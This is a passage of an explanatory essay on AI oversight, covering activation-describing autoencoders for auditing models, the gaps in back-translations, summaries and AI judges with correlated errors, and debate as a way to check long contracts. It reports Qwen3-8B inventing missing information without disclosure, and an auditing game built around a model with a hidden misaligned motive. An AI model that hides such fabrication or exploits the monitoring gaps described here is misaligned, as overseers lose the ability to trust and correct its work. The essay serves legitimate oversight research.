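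Dingeto found such codes in small experiments with stories built from templates, where the correct details were known. They appeared in all five runs of standard training. For some kinds of detail, the share that the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that was true. When Dingeto used a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded details that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true details kept their effect.

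Tests on larger models have found little sign of codes in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, reordered their passages and translated them into French, and the scores dropped only slightly. When Denamganaï had an outside model reword descriptions, the reconstruction moved only 2.1% as far as it did with a description from another conversation.

These tests are good at finding codes that depend on exact wording or order. They might miss the lantern code, because a paraphrase or a French translation would still mention a mirror. An independent reconstructor is a better test for the lantern code.

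Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study instead of the verbalizer. During training, added components have to predict chosen facts from the model's activations, which pushes the model to store those facts where a simple probe can find them. In a test on Pythia-160M, a very small model, a new probe separated the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones with a score of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

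The probe also worked when an adversary swapped true words in the descriptions for false ones, choosing the swaps that worsened the reconstruction score least. It scored 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.51. But this protection covers only facts that someone chose in advance, so an auditor who didn't already suspect the Russian problem would have had no probe for it.

### Knowledge that the model doesn't state

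Descriptions are most useful when they contain something that the model wouldn't tell an auditor who asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. The model guessed a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written or an essay writer's native language. It received either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from reading that text. It guessed better from the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question.

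The activations therefore held knowledge that the model didn't use when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both had only the text, so the text contains many of the clues. An auditor with a stronger model could find them without looking at activations.

In a second test, a judge had to work out the cause of a model's mistake from a description alone. Qwen3-8B was given 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each right answer, then a final question with the square beside a wrong one. If the model chose the marked answer, the square might have misled it, or it might have got the question wrong anyway. Bazzani and Mossing found out which by asking again without the square.

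The descriptions became more helpful for this early in training and then stopped improving. Changes to the method, such as letting the verbalizer see several layers, didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues on predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better at this prediction than reading the transcript alone.

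In a third test, a broken tool made clerical tasks impossible, and Qwen3-8B invented the missing information without disclosing this. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records". The judge found similar signs in only about 1% of the descriptions of honest transcripts, so these phrases are a useful warning. However, the results varied a lot between training runs.

Longer training sometimes made the descriptions less useful. Performance at identifying a book's period rose at first and then fell, even though the reconstructions kept improving. This supports Šekrst and Geld's point, because an auditor who chose the autoencoder with the best reconstruction score could get worse descriptions.

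Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded the verbalizer for claims that an AI judge could confirm. Using this reward briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate. When they used it throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vague. The judge gave no credit or penalty for claims about the model's inner state, so the reward did not directly train the verbalizer to describe the model's reasoning correctly.

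### Whether a description adds anything to the input

The auditor usually has the text the model read, so she learns nothing from a description that only repeats it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines two earlier methods, Patchscopes and LIT. Both insert activations from one model into a second model, which answers a question about them.

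Li and colleagues tested LIT and Patchscopes on one set of questions about facts such as a country's currency, and compared them with a model that received the question and the original text but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT answered 64% of the questions correctly and Patchscopes 38%. The model without activations also got 64%, so these questions can't show whether a method reads anything from the activations beyond the input.

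A better test needs facts that only the model under study has learned. Li and colleagues trained that model on biographies of invented people and then asked the second model about those people. They used three sets of biographies. In the first, details such as nationality fitted the person's name. In the second, they shuffled the details, and in the third they made up the countries too. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about each person's country.

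| Biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details fit the name | 36 | 17 | 72 |
| Details shuffled | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Countries invented | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LIT appeared to work well only when a name was enough for a good guess. Li and colleagues also reversed the setup, so that the second model knew the invented biographies and the model under study didn't. LIT then answered 12–45% of the questions correctly, depending on the topic. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but a faithful description of the model under study couldn't have contained facts it had never learned.

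In a natural language autoencoder, by contrast, the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study and receives no question that could prompt a guess. The two models therefore store much the same information, which makes it harder to tell whether a fact came from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. In the auditing game, the verbalizer had some information about the invented Oxford study because it was copied from the misaligned model. It may have decoded the motive from the activation, or it may have detected only the chocolate there and drawn the study from its weights. Either way, the auditor would get a useful clue about what the model had learned, but only a motive decoded from the activation would show that the motive was active when the model wrote the recipe.

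A description can also get much of its reconstruction score by repeating the input. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description, and it scored 0.64. An autoencoder that read the activations at 12 positions scored about 0.8, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11 consecutive tokens.

### Reasoning that never becomes words

In an ordinary chain of thought, a model chooses a word at each step and uses it as input to the next step. A model that reasons in *continuous vectors* passes a list of numbers directly to the next step without choosing a word. An auditor then has no written reasoning to read and may have to rely on a description of the vectors.

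The autoencoders discussed here were trained on models that write words, so their results apply to continuous reasoning only by analogy. In the closest test, Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer 4,913 mathematics problems without any written working. They took five descriptions of the activation just before each answer. A problem counted as a pass if a judge found a plausible technique in at least one description, such as Vieta's formula, which relates the roots of an equation to its coefficients. But a verbalizer that recognizes the type of problem could name a suitable technique even if the model had not used it. Performance on this test also declined with longer training.

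Reconstruction scores of 0.6–0.8 leave 20–40% of the variation between activations unexplained. The unexplained part could include a number on which the whole answer depends, and Dingeto's results suggest that specific details are lost first. Continuous reasoning may be even harder to describe, because the model's vectors don't have to stay close to anything it could put into words. One vector may also hold several possibilities at once. When Opus 4.6 had to choose a number, the descriptions suggested that it was considering both odd and even answers. A description that presented the reasoning as a single sequence of steps would leave out these alternatives.

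A series of decoded steps might not produce the model's answer, even if it is plausible. To find out, an auditor would have to change a step. Suppose a model works out the age of Shawna's father in vectors, and the description of one step reads "3 × 3 = 9". The auditor could change the 9 to an 8, run both descriptions through a reconstructor, and add the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's vector. If the model multiplies that number by 5, as the next decoded step describes, its answer should change from 45 to 40.

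Many such results, each matching the arithmetic, would be good evidence that the model follows the decoded steps. She would also need to make irrelevant edits of the same size to see how often the answer changes anyway. If the answer stays at 45, the model may have ignored the step, or it may also store the 9 somewhere else. The reconstructor may also have failed to convey the change, as may have happened when Opus 4.6 kept the rabbit.

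## What intermediate forms miss in open-ended text

A description of an activation usually keeps the general subject better than the details. An overseer who reads a summary, a back-translation or a table of answers instead of the original prose can miss details in the same way.

Unlike a translation or a formalized theorem, an essay, contract, story or piece of advice has no original to check it against, and many different texts would satisfy the overseer's request. She can still require the intermediate form to be faithful to the output, but it is harder to make sure the form includes everything relevant to her decision, because nobody can list in advance everything that bears on whether to sign a contract or publish a story.

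Suppose an English-speaking manager in Berlin asks an AI to write a German job reference for an excellent employee who is leaving. She doesn't know German, so she checks the reference by reading a back-translation and the answers to some questions about it.

### Counting texts and missed errors

Ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. A reference with just 30 places where the writer can choose between two wordings has over a billion possible versions. On average, more than a million versions share each set of answers, so the manager can't use the answers to tell those versions apart.

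That does no harm if the versions in a class are all acceptable or all unacceptable. A single question, "Should I sign this?", would be enough if the answer were reliable, but then someone else would have made her decision. The classes are likely to suit her purpose when the output is a dosage, because a few facts determine whether it is acceptable. They suit a letter less well, because its effect depends on the wording. If developers train the producer to get the right answers to a fixed list of questions, that training doesn't control what the list leaves out.

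A hundred-word summary can distinguish many more texts than ten answers can, and a full back-translation can distinguish even more. But whenever the intermediate form is shorter or less specific than the output, some different outputs will share the same form.

The manager might reply that she only needs to catch errors. If each of 20 independent questions has a 10% chance of exposing a given error, the chance that none of them exposes it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With 40 questions, it is about 1.5%.

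These figures assume that every question has some chance of exposing the error. Suppose instead that half of all errors are factual and half are errors of tone, and that each question has a 20% chance of exposing a factual error but no chance of exposing an error of tone. The average is still 10%, but 20 questions now miss about 1% of the factual errors and every error of tone, or about 51% of all errors. Asking more questions about facts can't bring that below 50%.

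The figures also assume that the questions are independent, which is not true when they resemble one another. If the 20 questions are four questions in five wordings each, all 20 miss the error 66% of the time. A model that writes the whole list will probably base it on the facts it treats as central, and errors may be more common elsewhere. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) found that, in summaries of whole books, sentences unrelated to any key fact were notably less faithful than the rest, especially when they concerned the narrative.

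Adding more models helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common. Shared errors also weaken majority votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

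A standard formula turns this overlap into a number of independent judges. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so by the formula they were worth 2.2 judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, and on some items those people disagreed a good deal, so a few of the 51 may be defensible readings. Even so, when all nine models agreed, they matched the majority only 91% of the time.

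### Tone, implication and cultural meaning

German has a familiar word for "you", *du*, and a polite one, *Sie*. If the AI system addresses an elderly customer as *du*, an accurate English back-translation still uses "you", so the manager can't tell from it that the letter was rude.

A renderer can also replace the output's tone with its own. The best recent evidence comes from a related task. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models translate literary texts and then revise their own translations up to four times. Professional translators graded the results, over a million words in total. The table shows how many points each score changed when the prompt only asked for a better translation.

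| Model | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

When the three models with the best first drafts revised their translations, the text read better but became slightly less accurate. Tan and colleagues conclude that the models were moving the text towards the style they tend to write in rather than finding and fixing mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 was no more likely to change words it had been unsure of than other words. When it revised without seeing the source, the accuracy score its translations received from an AI judge fell by 3.8 points, even though the prompt told it to keep the meaning.

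Back-translating for an overseer is a different task from revising a translation, but a back-translator with the same habit would turn a curt German letter into courteous English. The manager would then approve the letter without knowing that the German is curt.

Implication is even harder to render because it can depend on what a text omits. If a reference for a senior engineer praises only his punctuality and neat handwriting, an employer will infer that he was a poor engineer. Each sentence is positive, so the answer to "Does the reference contain any criticism?" is no. The manager could notice the omission in a full back-translation, but a summary such as "praises his reliability and care" would hide it.

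Even a full and accurate back-translation can mislead the overseer when a text's meaning depends on culture. German employers, for example, must write references that are both truthful and benevolent, and they have developed a code of conventional phrases.

| German phrase | Literal English | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| stets zu unserer vollsten Zufriedenheit | always to our fullest satisfaction | Very good |
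| stets zu unserer vollen Zufriedenheit | always to our full satisfaction | Good |
| zu unserer vollen Zufriedenheit | to our full satisfaction | Average |
| zu unserer Zufriedenheit | to our satisfaction | Barely adequate |

If the system writes that the employee did his work "zu unserer Zufriedenheit", the manager reads the back-translation, "to our satisfaction", and signs. German employers will take the phrase to mean that her excellent employee was barely adequate. The back-translation was faithful but left out this meaning. A renderer could explain the convention in a note if it knows it and recognizes that the manager doesn't.

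### Ambiguity that the renderer settles

Suppose a contract says that it "lasts for five years, and then for further periods of five years, unless either party gives a year's notice." The second comma suggests that either party can also give notice during the first five years. Without it, the notice would more naturally apply only to the renewals. If a renderer summarizes the clause as "lasts at least five years," the overseer sees only the second reading and doesn't know that the clause has another.

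In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), experts checked three commercial models' translations of the Greek physician Galen. The critical errors clustered around rare technical terms for body parts, diseases and substances. The paper suggests that a model should keep the Greek word for such a term, spelled in Latin letters, and add its best guess at the meaning in brackets, as expert translators do. It also suggests using the rarity of words in surviving Greek texts to find the passages that most need expert review.

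A renderer could likewise give both readings of the contract clause, but it would have to notice the ambiguity, which the comma makes easy to miss. It would also have to use such notes sparingly. Most sentences have some far-fetched second reading, and if the renderer noted them all, the overseer would soon stop looking at the notes.

### Emphasis and scope in summaries

A summary can change the impression a text gives without making any false statements. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compares two summaries of a BBC article about meat in South Africa. The human-written summary reports a study's finding that burgers and sausages contained donkey, water buffalo and goat, while the AI system's summary describes a "growing scandal".

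Pastorino and Moosavi estimated how often 27 summarization systems introduced such an interpretation, which they call *framing*. Human summaries did so for about 31% of articles on health and science and 53% of those on politics, and many of the larger models exceeded both figures. Three AI judges labelled the summaries, and Pastorino and Moosavi corrected for the judges' errors using 320 summaries labelled by experts. The experts had found framing in 78% of the summaries that the judges called framed and in 16% of the others. The correction gives every summary one of those two values, so no system could score below 16% or above 78%. The real differences between systems may therefore be larger, and the systems tested are old.

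*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) found that summaries of interviews and product reviews changed the sentiment of the source 22% of the time. With reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. In 6% of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the beginning of the source than to the middle. The models in this study were small or old too. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that summaries combining several news articles stayed closest to whichever article the model had read first.

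The best-documented distortion is in the scope of claims. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries broadened the conclusions, for example by turning "patients in the trial had less pain" into "the drug reduces pain", or a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. For the same medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in experts' summaries.

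Across the models, a prompt to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, while reducing the randomness of the output lowered the odds by 76%. The Claude models didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee finished testing in March 2025, so current models may behave differently.

An overseer who reads only a summary faces the counting problem. Suppose an AI system writes a long report on a drug. One version limits its claims to the patients in the trial, and another claims far too much. If both summaries say "the drug reduces pain", she can't tell which report she is approving.

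A summary may also contain claims that the text doesn't support. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator graded 51 AI summaries of clinical trials from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful) in six categories. The summaries scored lowest on unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55. The next lowest was factual accuracy, which covers errors in the trials' numerical results, at 2.29.

The overseer could pay a bilingual reader to compare the summary with the text, but the result depends on what she asks the reader to judge. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied collections in which people gave each summary a single label, faithful or unfaithful. One false sentence should make a summary unfaithful, but the labels often followed the average quality of the sentences, so a mostly correct summary could be labelled faithful.

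In the largest collection, five AI judges all objected to at least one sentence in 14% of the summaries that people had called faithful. The figure was 40% in another collection, and 2% and 7% in the remaining two. An annotator reviewed samples of these sentences and found that between half and nine tenths of the objections in each collection were right. Some of the confirmed errors were only stray text from the news website. Asking the reader to judge every sentence should catch more of the other errors, but it would take more of the reader's time.

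### Effects that build up over a long text

Some properties of a text can't be found in any single sentence. In a long contract, forty clauses might each favour the supplier slightly, and any lawyer would accept each one alone. An essay can call one side's policies "plans" and the other's "schemes" throughout. A novel can gradually give the reader reasons to distrust its narrator.

Context affects the translation of even individual sentences. When Tan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 translate passages of about 2,000 words whole instead of sentence by sentence, the score an AI judge gave it rose from 83.4 to 90.0. But they split longer works into pieces of that size, and human judges in a separate comparison saw only 200 to 300 words at a time, so a change that develops over a hundred pages would not have affected any of their scores.

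Literary quality is also hard to judge in a single text. In *Better Literary Translation* (2026), four leading models had 88.9% agreement on which translation systems were better, but the correlation between their rankings of individual samples was only 0.36 to 0.62. Human judges would need to know both languages and have literary training, and the paper notes that such people are scarce and expensive.

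### Several forms, and questions from the overseer

The manager could ask for several forms that miss different things. A back-translation would show her what the reference says, a list of conventional phrases would explain the code, and a note on forms of address would cover *du* and *Sie*. She would have more to read and more false alarms to deal with, and the extra forms help only if they really do miss different things.

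Intermediate forms may share errors even when different companies' models produce them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Weak judges with unusual errors make a panel more independent, but they also add errors. The larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, up from 90.0%, while the three leading models alone reached 93.3%.

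Changing the question may expose more errors than changing the model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 items on which a model built to choose between fixed answers had been confidently wrong. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would have been expected. One possible explanation in the paper is that the wording of the criterion led every model to the same answer. If so, three models asked "Is the reference positive?" will tend to make the same mistake, and one model asked "How would a German employer grade this employee?" could catch it.

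The manager is the best person to choose such questions because she knows what the reference is for. It also helps if the producer can't predict them. Suppose 100 questions are worth asking about a reference, three of them would expose a certain fault, and she has time for ten. If she always asks the same ten and none of those three is among them, she will never find the fault. If she picks ten at random each time, she will miss it in 73% of references, but the chance of missing it in ten references in a row is only 4%, so this protects her later employees better than the first one.

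The manager still has to think of the questions, and they will reflect what she already expects to go wrong. If she has never heard of the German code, she has no reason to ask about it.

### A format that can be checked

For a high-stakes text, she could give up free prose. Her company's lawyers could approve one German sentence for each grade. She would choose "very good", and the software would insert "stets zu unserer vollsten Zufriedenheit". As with grammar trees, experts settle the meaning once, and she approves something she understands.

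The drawback is that every reference for a very good employee reads the same. If the writer adds a paragraph about what made a particular employee special, nobody has checked it, and it may undercut the grade. Contracts have the same weakness. The parties can put dates, sums and notice periods in fixed fields with standard clauses, but one free-text sentence giving precedence to a side letter could override them all. The method assumes that everything important fits the format and that nothing outside the format can change the meaning of its contents.

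### Debate over one passage

Some texts must be free-form, long and exact. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) use contracts as their example and note that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. If developers need thousands of verdicts to train a model, having experts read every contract in full would be too expensive.

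In their proposal, one AI system defends the contract and writes out its reasoning in steps a person could check. A second system looks for a fault and points to exactly where it is. The human judges only the disputed passage. With the five-year contract, the second system would point to the comma and explain how a party could use it to leave early. The first would have to defend the clause as written.

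Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of human judgements needed does not depend on the contract's length. The honest system needs little more computing power than it would need to solve the problem without convincing anyone, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The result also covers human judgements that vary between occasions. They formalized one of the main theorems in Lean, so the assumptions deserve more scrutiny than the mathematics.

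Debate assumes that a person with enough time could check the whole argument step by step, and that the systems can predict what human judges would say about a passage. An honest system can win only if it finds the fault, and two copies of one model may both miss it. As evidence that debate works in practice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which debaters used short quotations from a long article to persuade a judge of the answer to a question, which is easier than finding an unknown fault in a contract.

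An overseer who can't read the contract's language needs a bilingual lawyer to check the disputed passage, but checking one passage costs far less than checking eighty pages. If the passage depends on a definition elsewhere in the contract, the debaters would have to bring in that definition, and they might disagree about it too.

Debate could even handle the forty clauses that each favour the supplier slightly. The second system could claim that at least thirty of them do, the first could dispute one of the thirty, and the lawyer would read that clause. This works because the complaint can be split into claims about single passages. A reader's growing distrust of a narrator may not split this way, in which case the judge would have to read the whole book.
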